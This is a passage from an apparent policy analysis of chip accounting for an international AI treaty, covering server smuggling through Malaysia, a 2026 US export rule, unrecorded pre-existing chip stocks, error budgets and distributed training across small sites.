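When one country ships servers to another, both should record the shipment. In September 2026, Epoch AI compared Malaysia's and China's records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

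The gap is $3.2 billion, which would be roughly 100,000 chips at the average price implied by the Supermicro case, about $31,000 per chip. That is an upper-end illustration, because not every server contains AI chips. Countries also value shipments differently, and one may record where goods were made while the other records where they last changed ships. Some of the servers may also appear in the other cases, so adding this figure to theirs could count those servers twice.

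An outside research group noticed this gap almost nine months after the two-year period ended, although the two governments had held the figures all along. China, the receiving country, had recorded the larger amount. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so importers had little reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs.

### From a serial number back to a buyer

In November 2026 Bloomberg found an Nvidia server rack in Shanghai through a loan filing. A Chinese company had offered the rack as collateral, and the documents included its serial number. A public warranty database listed the manufacturer as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, and the model as one with 72 Blackwell chips. Such racks can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and Nvidia's chief executive had once claimed they were too big to smuggle, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to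 Alice Huang*.

Gigabyte initially declined to name its customer. Three days after Bloomberg's report, it said it had traced the serial numbers to shipments to a Malaysian company in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. It did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* reports that the data center has ties to a former Megaspeed executive, but that Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted chips there.

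Looking up the rack's last recorded buyer, as one would with Shavit's proposed directory of chip owners, took three days. But noticing that the rack was in the wrong country took about a year and required a journalist with access to Chinese loan documents.

### What critics and defenders of accounting can claim

Critics of accounting can point out that hundreds of thousands of chips appear to have vanished from a supply chain that the US government had made a priority. Nearly all of them came from Nvidia, which had its own reasons to know its customers. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check the installation, yet Epoch AI still lists the order's 2,400 chips among the alleged diversions.

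Defenders can reply that export controls fall well short of chip accounting, because nobody was responsible for comparing what a company bought with what it still had. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said the United States wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). On December 1, 2026, his successor told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips". He had asked Washington for a list of buyers, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Yet a year earlier, a commercial data company had compiled Megaspeed's imports from customs records, including Malaysia's.

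Malaysia requires no license to import AI chips and did not require permits to export American ones until July 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Singapore, which does not enforce other countries' export controls, complained that it had received little information from the United States for its own investigation in 2025.

A basic registry with random checks would have caught a shortfall as large as Megaspeed's almost immediately. If 50,000 of 136,000 registered processors were missing, and inspectors asked the company to produce seven of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one missing processor would be

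1 − (1 − 50,000/136,000)^7 ≈ 0.96

With a complete registry and access to the chips, seven checks would take little work compared with the two years the US government spent on the case.

Several smuggling cases came to light through the kind of discrepancy that accounting looks for, such as imports that exceed the chips on site. Defenders can cite these cases, but the known cases overstate how often discrepancies expose smugglers, because a smuggler whose paperwork matched would be less likely to be caught. Epoch AI's median assumption is that three-quarters of the smuggling has never surfaced.

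Routine customs inspections have caught some shipments before they left. In October 2026, Malaysian officers found 30 servers with AI chips that had been declared as electrical parts, after seizing 72 servers in June, according to the Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). At eight chips per server, a common configuration, the two seizures would total about 800 chips.

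### The export rule of November 2026

The United States has since extended its controls to what happens after a sale, through an interim Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. Exempt recipients must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), another law firm's summary, also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a different exception.

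The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies rent remotely. Suppliers need a license if they know that a data center anywhere will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of computing speed in US export rules. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates that to about 750 H100s, which is 47 times the 16 that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities.

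Exporters are expected to keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers and their ownership. If the data center won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorization if their use changes.

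These duties would give Washington a better record of where chips are supposed to be and who uses them, but inspectors would still need to count the chips to find out whether they are there. The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department previously advised that renting out computing capacity was outside its regulations, and supported a bill to change that.

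Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents does not include rented chips. Renting leaves no discrepancy in the accounts, because the chips stay in the data center where the registry lists them. To detect renting, inspectors would have to monitor what the declared data center does.

### When a government is the diverter

Defenders of accounting can also reply that a treaty would bind the receiving country too. China has no obligation to enforce American export controls, and dealers there can advertise restricted chips openly. Under a treaty, China would have to register imported chips and admit inspectors to sites like the one in Shanghai. Private smugglers would then have to deceive the authorities in both the exporting and receiving countries, which should reduce smuggling considerably.

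The reply is weaker if the receiving government wants the hidden chips for itself. Much of what outsiders know about smuggling comes from records inside China, which such a government could falsify or keep secret.

| Evidence of diversion | Where the records were | Could the receiving government remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed's imports exceed the chips at its sites | Malaysian and Indonesian customs, Nvidia | Not without help abroad |
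| The front company in the Supermicro case bought more than it could use | The seller and US investigators | Not without help abroad |
| China recorded more server imports than Malaysia recorded exports | Customs services in both countries | Yes, by leaving the imports out |
| Dealers advertise restricted chips | China | Yes, by closing the market and buying through its own agents |
| A loan filing lists a restricted rack | Chinese bank and regulators | Yes, by paying for the rack itself |

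If China had recorded only $0.6 billion of server imports from Malaysia, the two countries' figures would have matched and Epoch AI would have found nothing. The resale estimate was also possible only because dealers wanted customers to find them. A treaty that led smugglers and dealers to hide their trade better could therefore lower the detection rate even as it reduced the number of smuggled chips.

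There is already some evidence of official involvement, though not of a secret state program. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. In Shanghai, a leasing firm owned by a local government agency financed a second server containing restricted chips. Researchers and journalists could find these purchases because the buyers left them in ordinary records. A government hiding a cluster from treaty inspectors would presumably be more careful.

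Records outside the receiving country would remain. The estimate of Megaspeed's shortfall relied on customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia and on visits by an American company, so inspectors could have made it without any cooperation from China. Accounting can detect the loss of chips that a state has to buy abroad, even when a government is responsible, as long as the countries along the route keep honest records.

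The smuggling cases don't show what would happen if a government diverted chips already inside its own country. If the Chinese government took Huawei processors from a Chinese data center, or the US government took Nvidia processors from an American one, no foreign customs service would record it, and the owner, the seller and the police would all answer to the government taking the chips. The other government would have to rely on international inspectors who had recorded the chips as they left the fab and could later demand to see them.

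## Chips made before the counting began

Inspectors can record chips leaving a fab only if they are there at the time. By the time an agreement starts, chips equivalent to tens of millions of H100s will have left fabs with no inspector present. The records for those chips will start with whatever each state declares.

Inspectors can watch every part of the chip count as it happens except the opening stock, the chips made before counting began. If a state leaves chips off its first declaration, no later balance will show them missing, however exactly inspectors measure production and destruction.

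A government would also know the starting date well in advance. Negotiations could last for years, giving it time to choose which chips to hide, move them and alter the paperwork. Inspectors in South Africa could at least compare the country's opening inventory with the plant's operating records, but the government there wanted them to succeed.

### What outsiders can reconstruct

The most detailed public estimates of the existing stock come from Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten use them to divide the world's AI chips by owner:

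| Owner | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch AI names | 15.7 million | 78 percent |
| Chinese companies | 1.12 million | 6 percent |
| Other owners | 3.36 million | 17 percent |
| Total | 20.2 million | 100 percent |

Koopmanschap and Barten give these figures in chips, but the unit is almost certainly H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the total sold by the end of 2025 as roughly 20 million H100e. The unit matters because inspectors have to find physical chips, and one million missing H100e could be about 430,000 of Google's TPUv7 processors, each 2.3 times as fast as an H100, or 1.5 million of Amazon's slower Trainium2 chips.

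The "other" owners are a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would identify many of them and many of the Chinese owners, leaving "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They offer the figure as a rough guess and do not derive it.

A developer with a million H100e could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, was using about 1.19 million H100e for all its work at the end of 2025. There is no reason to think that one owner holds the whole unexplained remainder, but a small part of it would be enough to break a strict agreement.

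A few companies own most of the stock, which makes the first part of a census easy. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. If these five companies shared their chip records, inspectors would have a record of most of the world's capacity within weeks.

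Estimates of China's share depend on the method. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes just over 5 percent of the total to Chinese companies at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a newer estimate, based on customs records, that about 10 percent of all AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. The two estimates cover different periods, and the first is by owner while the second is by location. Even so, they differ by about a factor of two, which is a lot of uncertainty about a number the United States would want to know before signing an agreement.

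These totals are already out of date. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100e were less than a year old at the end of that year. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued throughout 2026, buyers would add another 33 million H100e, bringing the total to about 53 million. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's processors, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of what all companies had sold by the end of 2025.

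### Errors as large as the missing million

"Traced to an owner" overstates what is known about the 15.7 million chips, because nobody has followed them individually. For Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing the company's revenue by estimated prices. It then allocates them to buyers using Nvidia's occasional statements, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending.

Estimates of chip sales based on revenue depend heavily on the assumed price. Nvidia's chief executive said that the company had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates the revenue at about $126 billion, which implies 5 million Hoppers at $25,000 each but only 4.2 million at $30,000. For the newer Blackwell generation, Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million chips through October 2025, whereas Nvidia's figure is 3 million. Epoch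 AI suggests several possible reasons for the 460,000-chip gap but does not resolve it.

Epoch AI (2026) reports in its changelog that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly from the "other" category, which inflated both that category and the world total by around 1 million H100e. This bookkeeping error, corrected in April 2026, was as large as the whole remainder that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay unexplained. A gap of a million H100e in estimates like these, or no gap at all, is therefore poor evidence of whether anyone is hiding chips.

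Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts Nvidia chips only from 2022, Google chips from 2023 and other designers' chips from 2024, and it omits smaller chipmakers. It also doesn't subtract chips that have failed. Epoch AI considers both effects small, because sales have grown so quickly that recent chips make up most of the total. That is reasonable for measuring the industry, but a treaty inspector would care about a few thousand processors from 2021 if they were in a hidden data center.

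Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't tell inspectors where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies but doesn't give their locations, and American companies often build data centers abroad. Koopmanschap and Barten compared Epoch AI's survey of large data centers with the world total and found that the sites it identified held only 15 percent of the stock.

Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) were operating at the end of 2025. The other 4 to 8 million had left the seller but were still with server makers, in transit or waiting for installation. If an agreement had started then, a fifth or more of the world's stock would not yet have been installed, and those are the chips a dishonest owner could most easily set aside.

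### How inspectors would rebuild the record

Inspectors with legal access to company files would account for existing chips much better than outsiders working from revenue. Scher and colleagues propose that member states' intelligence services and police work together to locate these chips. The agencies would combine supply-chain records with mandatory reports from owners, then follow up with electricity data, informants and challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspect site at another party's request.

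Chip designers' sales records are the natural place to start, but they often don't identify the final owner. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that servers packaged by Nvidia itself brought in only about a fifth of its data-center revenue. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble or sell most of the other servers, so inspectors would also need the server makers' records.

Suppose Nvidia's files show 100,000 chips going to one server maker. The server maker's files show that it sold 97,000 in finished servers, and inspectors find the other 3,000 in its warehouse. The buyers of those servers declare 92,000 chips. Inspectors now know that 5,000 chips are undeclared and which customers to ask about them. If a government bought servers through a front company and declared none of them, the purchase would appear in this comparison, provided the seller had not falsified its files.

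Google and Amazon are harder to check in this way because they design chips mainly for their own data centers. Google's processors amount to almost 4 million H100e. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Amazon had deployed 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, or 1.3 to 2 million H100e. Together, the two companies' chips make up more than a quarter of the world's stock, and most of them have no independent buyer whose records inspectors could compare with the designer's. Inspectors would have to go to the manufacturers instead, which for Google means Broadcom, the company that places the orders with TSMC.

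The problem is worse where one government has authority over everyone involved. You et al. estimate that Huawei produced about 710,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 and 2025, which would be more than three-fifths of the 1.12 million that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to Chinese companies. TSMC's and Samsung's records could confirm many of the imported dies and memory stacks in those processors, but for processors made from Chinese dies, the fab, the designer and the buyers all answer to Beijing. China's inspectors would have a somewhat better check on American chips because TSMC made most of them in Taiwan, though Beijing might not trust records from there.

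After comparing the files, inspectors would visit the declared sites and check the chips against the list. Scher and colleagues would then consolidate the stock by requiring owners to move any group of chips larger than 16 H100e into a monitored facility. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only this one includes consolidation.

Consolidation would simplify later inspections. After the deadline, an inspector who finds 72 processors in a warehouse would no longer have to work out who bought them and whether the owner declared them, because the processors would be a violation wherever they came from. Consolidation would also let inspectors physically count everything that owners hand over and use the count to correct the records. The large cloud companies already keep their chips in data centers that could become monitored facilities, so smaller owners, such as a university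 with three eight-chip servers, would have to do most of the moving.

But consolidation gathers only the chips that owners bring or inspectors find. If a state has left 50,000 H100e off its declaration and altered the sales records to match, it will not deliver them by the deadline.

### Whether growth makes old chips unimportant

Defenders of accounting can reply that the problem shrinks by itself. If inspectors record every new chip and the world's stock keeps growing, chips from before the count become a smaller and smaller part of it. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year and nothing fails, their share after t years is

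share = 1 ÷ 2.5^t

The table applies this to the 20.2 million H100e of late 2025, and to a hidden stock of 1 million.

| Years after the count begins | World stock (millions of H100e) | All earlier chips, as a share | Hidden million, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.2 | 100 percent | 5.0 percent |
| 1 | 50.5 | 40 percent | 2.0 percent |
| 2 | 126 | 16 percent | 0.8 percent |
| 3 | 316 | 6.4 percent | 0.3 percent |

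Epoch AI measured 2.5-fold growth in the capacity added each quarter, but the total stock grew faster than that in 2025. If we start from the 13 million H100e added that year, the shares would be about 38, 15 and 6 percent, so the simpler formula is close enough.

Whether such growth will last is much less certain. Spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that it will keep growing quickly after 2026. If the stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, chips made before counting began would still make up 30 percent of it after three years.

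The calculation also assumes that states keep making chips. If an agreement stops production, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow, the hidden million remains 5 percent of the stock as long as hidden and declared chips fail at the same rate. But the hidden chips would matter more, because inspectors would keep the declared chips from prohibited work, and Koopmanschap and Barten propose switching off any declared chips that can't be verified. The hidden chips might then be the only ones available for a prohibited training run.

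A share of the world's chip stock is the wrong measure for a treaty that prohibits training above a fixed size, because a state's ability to carry out a given run depends on how many chips it has and how long it can use them, not on how many declared chips exist elsewhere. The share matters more under a looser agreement that lets everyone keep building. There, a state with a hidden 0.3 percent could gain only a limited advantage before the others noticed and responded with far larger resources.

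### How long hidden chips stay useful

The number of hidden chips drops only as they fail or their owner gives them up. Epoch AI says the typical lifespan of an AI chip is probably 3 to 6 years, but that the exact figure is controversial. It adds that many chips from 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

These are estimates for commercial owners, who retire some working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity. A government that could not replace its hidden chips would have reason to keep them longer, use broken ones for parts and store some as spares. Chips in a secret cluster may therefore stay in use longer than these estimates suggest.

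As a rough model, suppose that a third of the remaining chips fail each year, which gives an average life of three years, or that a sixth do, which gives six years. Of 1 million hidden H100e, the following would still work:

| Years after the count begins | Average life of three years | Average life of six years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 667,000 | 833,000 |
| 2 | 444,000 | 694,000 |
| 3 | 296,000 | 579,000 |
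| 5 | 132,000 | 402,000 |

Real chips may not fail at a steady rate. Two-thirds of the stock at the end of 2025 was less than a year old, and if most chips lasted at least three years and then wore out, few of these newer chips would fail before 2028. If chips lasted six years, most of the newer ones would run into 2031.

Better algorithms work in the opposite direction, because they reduce the computing that a developer needs for a model of a given ability. On the estimate of a threefold reduction each year, which Scher and colleagues cite, the 296,000 H100e left after three years in the shorter-lived case could do the work of 8 million at the start:

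296,000 × 3³ ≈ 8 million

The figure is 15.6 million in the longer-lived case. Under these conditions, hidden chips would become less dangerous only if more than two-thirds of them failed every year.

An agreement might slow algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research that advances frontier AI, partly because models trained within their computing limits could otherwise keep becoming more capable. If the restrictions reduced the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.2-fold, hidden chips with an average life of six years would stay about as useful as they were on the first day, and chips with shorter lives would become less useful. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much research bans could achieve. States would also need a way to verify the bans, and a secret project would have the least reason to obey them. Old chips will therefore become less of a problem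 over time only if they fail faster than algorithms improve, and the available estimates of both rates suggest that they don't.

### Starting the records before an agreement

The dilution argument is strongest before an agreement, while companies are still adding chips at full speed. If states sign at the end of 2028, after three years of 2.5-fold growth from 20.2 million H100e, then the earlier they start recording new chips, the smaller the share of the stock they will have to reconstruct afterwards.

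| Recording of new chips begins | Stock made before recording (H100e) | Share of the stock at signing | Hidden chips if states conceal 5 percent of the unrecorded stock (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 50.5 million | 16 percent | 2.5 million |
| End of 2027 | 126 million | 40 percent | 6.3 million |
| At signing, end of 2028 | 316 million | 100 percent | 15.8 million |

The 5 percent is an assumption, but the ratio between the rows doesn't depend on it. Two years of records would reduce the possible hidden stock to about a sixth of its size without them. The chips still missing from the record would also be at least two years old at signing, so some would already have failed.

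Governments would probably also be more honest in early records. A government that falsifies its records in 2027 has to do so for a treaty that may never exist, then keep the false entries consistent for years. Falsifying them during negotiations would be easier, because the government would know what inspectors were going to compare. This argument is weaker for classified purchases, which a government might leave out of a civilian register from the start for ordinary reasons of secrecy.

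A government would have its own uses for such records before any treaty. ChinaTalk argues that the United States cannot enforce its existing export controls, or learn how Chinese companies get around them, without a "know your customer" scheme, which requires sellers of computing to identify their buyers. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their agreement in stages, and they warn that monitoring would get harder the longer states wait, because hardware would spread and the supply chain would become less concentrated.

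### Objections from cost and secrecy

Even if registering a chip and checking it occasionally cost $100, that would add only 0.4 percent to the average $25,000 price of a Hopper. Consolidation would cost more, because owners would have to pay for transport and for space in a monitored facility, and would lose the use of their chips during the move. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement as a whole would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but argue that the danger from superintelligent AI justifies them.

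Companies may object more strongly to the loss of secrecy. Google doesn't publish how many of its own processors it has, and AMD rarely separates its AI chip revenue from its other data-center sales. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-center revenue, so analysts must work out how much each one buys. Competitors who obtained a register could see who was expanding and which chips they preferred. A foreign government could also use it as a list of targets for theft or sabotage. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that commercial and legal objections may stop a scheme before any technical limit does.

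Governments could reduce the risk by leaving the records with the companies until an agreement exists. Each company would list its chips every quarter and publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that doesn't reveal the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed an entry. If states later signed an agreement, the company would show inspectors the lists, and inspectors would recompute the codes. A match would prove that the company had not altered its lists since publishing the codes, but inspectors would still have to compare the lists with the manufacturers' records to find out whether the company had omitted any chips.

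## How large a cluster the accounts could miss

Missing chips matter only if there are enough of them to do something the agreement prohibits. A few hundred H100s could exceed the strictest proposed limit on training within three months, while exceeding the most permissive limits would take hundreds of thousands. Accounts accurate enough for an agreement with a permissive limit may therefore miss enough chips to break a strict one.

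### From chips to training runs

The size of a training run is the number of operations the chips perform:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a developer gets only a fraction of that speed, called the utilization. At a utilization of 40 percent, 10,000 H100s running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) perform

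10,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the computation used to train several well-known models, using developers' reports and Epoch AI's estimates. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so the 10,000 H100s could do one and a half times as much.

| Hidden H100s | Operations in 90 days | Comparison |
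|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 | About the same as DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24) |
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.5 times GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | Almost 5 times GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25) |
| 660,000 | 2.0 × 10^27 | About 30 times GPT-5 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's median estimate of the capacity smuggled into China through 2025.

A secret project might do worse than this if it had poor networking or could not replace broken chips. It might also do better, because an H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. A developer also needs computing for experiments, so not all the hidden chips would be available for the final run.

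None of these models is still at the frontier. The largest AI data center in Epoch AI's *Data centers* is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with a computing capacity of 1.11 million H100e. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e would have less than 1 percent of that capacity, and one of 100,000 about 9 percent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100e within two years if trends hold.

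### What the proposed agreements would prohibit

The proposed limits on training differ by a factor of a thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four specify a limit, while the others focus on how to verify one.

| Proposal | Training prohibited above | H100s that reach the limit in 90 days | Share of 20 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations | 325 | 0.0016 percent |
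| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 3,250 | 0.016 percent |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 | 325,000 | 1.6 percent |

The proposals by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre are stricter than their 10^27 limit alone would make them. Both would require a license above 10^25 operations, which 10,000 hidden H100s would reach in 29 days. Both would also cap how fast a cluster may run, at 10^19 operations a second for Miotti and colleagues (roughly 10,000 H100s at full speed) and 10^20 for Aguirre (roughly 100,000).

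Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. They would also prohibit training an existing model further with more than 10^23 operations, which 33 H100s could perform in 90 days. Their limit of 16 H100e outside monitored facilities leaves a wide margin for a single group of chips, since 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

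Hidden chips can also make up for small numbers by running for longer. Instead of 325 H100s for 90 days, a state could use 40 for two years. Developers rarely train for so long today, because a run that starts later with better chips and methods would overtake the slow one. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth attempting:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H, g_S and g_I are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, expressed as natural logarithms. At current rates T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under the draft treaty hardware would improve by 6 percent a year, software by 50 percent and spending by 3 percent, which gives

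T = 1 ÷ (ln 1.06 + ln 1.5 + ln 1.03) ≈ 2 years

An agreement that slows AI development therefore makes small hidden clusters more useful, although two years also give an informant more time to come forward.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose clerks get one record in 1,000 wrong in a registry of 20 million chips, and each mistake is as likely to add a chip as to leave one out. The registry then has 20,000 wrong entries, but most of them cancel, and the typical error in the total is only

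√20,000 ≈ 141 chips

If a state deliberately leaves out 20,000 chips, the errors don't cancel out, because every false entry changes the total in the same direction. Some honest mistakes also accumulate. A company that recorded each eight-chip server as a single chip would undercount every shipment. But inspectors who discovered the mistake could correct all the entries at once, and the company would have no reason to resist.

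Inspectors can combine independent random errors, such as those in a plutonium balance, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, but they have to add concealed chips directly. If a state can leave 100,000 chips out of its opening declaration and hide another 10,000 at its fabs, it can conceal 110,000 in total.

The illustrative budget below assumes a world stock of 20 million H100e, one year after the accounting begins. Each entry is the capacity a state could hide without inspectors noticing.

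| Source of hidden chips | Loose checks (H100e) | Tight checks (H100e) | Budget for a total of 10,000 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted opening stock | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 6,000 |
| Errors in production counts | 150,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Diversion after sale | 330,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False scrapping | 60,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,540,000 | 112,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of the stock | 7.7 percent | 0.56 percent | 0.05 percent |

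With loose checks, the opening stock would omit the million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unexplained. Inspectors could count memory stacks only to within 5 percent in an industry the size of China's, smuggling would continue at the yearly average of Epoch AI's median estimate, and one scrapping report in ten would be false.

With tight checks, a census accounts for nine-tenths of the missing million, and a shortage of memory limits how many chips a fab can hide. Each year, inspectors randomly check 60,000 chips in the registry and about 1,800 scrapped chips. If a state has hidden 1,000 chips from either group, the checks on that group have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. For simplicity, each registered or scrapped chip counts as one H100e.

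The totals are worst cases, because one state could hardly exploit every weakness fully, and many smuggled chips would end up with private companies that might declare them. But production errors, diversion and false scrapping can add to the hidden stock every year.

With tight checks, the accounts could still miss 112,000 H100e. About nine-tenths of that, or 100,000 H100e, consists of chips that already existed when the accounts began but were never listed. Even perfect monitoring of new and registered chips would leave them hidden. At 40 percent utilization, the full 112,000 H100e would perform 10^27 operations in about 260 days, enough to break even the most permissive limits within a year.

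To keep the total below 10,000, the overall error must be less than 0.05 percent of the stock. If that error is divided as in the table, inspectors would have to list 99.97 percent of the 20 million H100e that existed at the start, missing no more than 6,000. The accounts would have to be about thirty times more accurate still to rule out a hidden cluster of 325 H100s, which could break the draft treaty's limit within 90 days.

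The tight total is close to a forecast by the AI Futures Project, whose *Plan A* describes an agreement between the United States and China. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports one member's median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert roughly 0.5 percent of the world's computing. On a stock of 20 million H100e, that is 100,000 H100e.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives another figure from the same analysis, that inspectors could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. It describes the missing 1.5 percent both as a share of all chips and as a share of China's chips. The first reading gives 300,000 H100e. The second gives about 17,000, if Chinese companies own the 1.12 million H100e that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to them.

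### Training on many small sites

A limit of 16 H100e per group would give little protection if many small groups could work together. Until recently they could not, because chips in a training run exchange enormous amounts of data. Connections inside a data center typically carry more than 400 gigabits a second, thousands of times as much as a household internet line.

A family of methods called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) avoids most of this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then sends the others a compressed summary of how its copy has changed. The sites average the changes and continue. Rahman, who works at MIRI, modeled how much training a developer could do this way with at most 16 H100e per site, a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection and about two years.

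| Operations | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost | Ordinary run of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 32 H100s | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | 544 GH200s | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 101 | 1,616 GH200s | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 6.6 × 10^25 (GPT-5) | 2,880 | 46,080 H100s | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

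The GH200 is an Nvidia chip with the same computing speed as an H100 but more memory. The number of operations accounts for the losses from training at separate sites. The last column also accounts for the small memory at each site, which forces the developer to train a smaller model on more data than is efficient.

The last column doesn't support Rahman's conclusion that such training can produce models as capable as current frontier models. A developer who matched GPT-5's training operations would get a model about as good as one trained with 1.9 × 10^25 operations in one data center, slightly less computing than GPT-4 used. Rahman considers this adjustment too pessimistic when a model is only moderately small for its data, but the largest runs in the table use 31 to 51 times the efficient amount of data. The case against a limit of 10^24 operations is much stronger, since two sites are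 enough to exceed it.

All these figures are extrapolated from small experiments. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about half the draft treaty's limit. Rahman derived the efficiency losses from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, but the largest runs in the table involve more than a thousand. He considers the conclusion that developers can exceed the limits robust, but calls the exact values above 10^26 very uncertain.

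The accounts cover chips wherever they are, so splitting them among many sites doesn't hide them. Splitting also makes the accounts more useful, because the developer needs more chips for the same result. With connections of 100 megabits a second between sites, reaching 10^25 operations costs about three times as much as at one site. A state confident of hiding a single large cluster would have little reason to accept the extra cost.

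The accounts would show no discrepancy, however, if the developer used chips it was allowed to have, because inspectors would find every chip where the registry lists it. Two groups of 16 H100e, each small enough to go unmonitored under the draft treaty, could together perform more than 10^24 operations. Rahman therefore recommends limiting memory as well as speed. A limit on speed alone would let an owner choose 50 older A100 chips, which together are about as fast as 16 H100s but have three times the memory, and so can hold a larger model.

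A developer could try to use chips made before the registry began. Rahman overlooks these in writing that using unregistered chips would require large-scale smuggling or fabrication. The 1,616 chips in the GPT-4 example are less than 0.01 percent of a stock of 20 million.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that several countermeasures together make it highly unlikely that anyone could keep an illicit distributed training operation secret. That is plausible for an operation with thousands of sites, which would need many technicians and suppliers, but less plausible for one with two sites and 32 chips between them.

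### How fast the required computing falls

If better training methods divide the computing needed for a given ability by r each year, an ability that needs 10,000 H100e today will need 10,000 ÷ r^t H100e after t years.

| Yearly reduction | After 1 year (H100e) | After 3 years (H100e) | After 5 years (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
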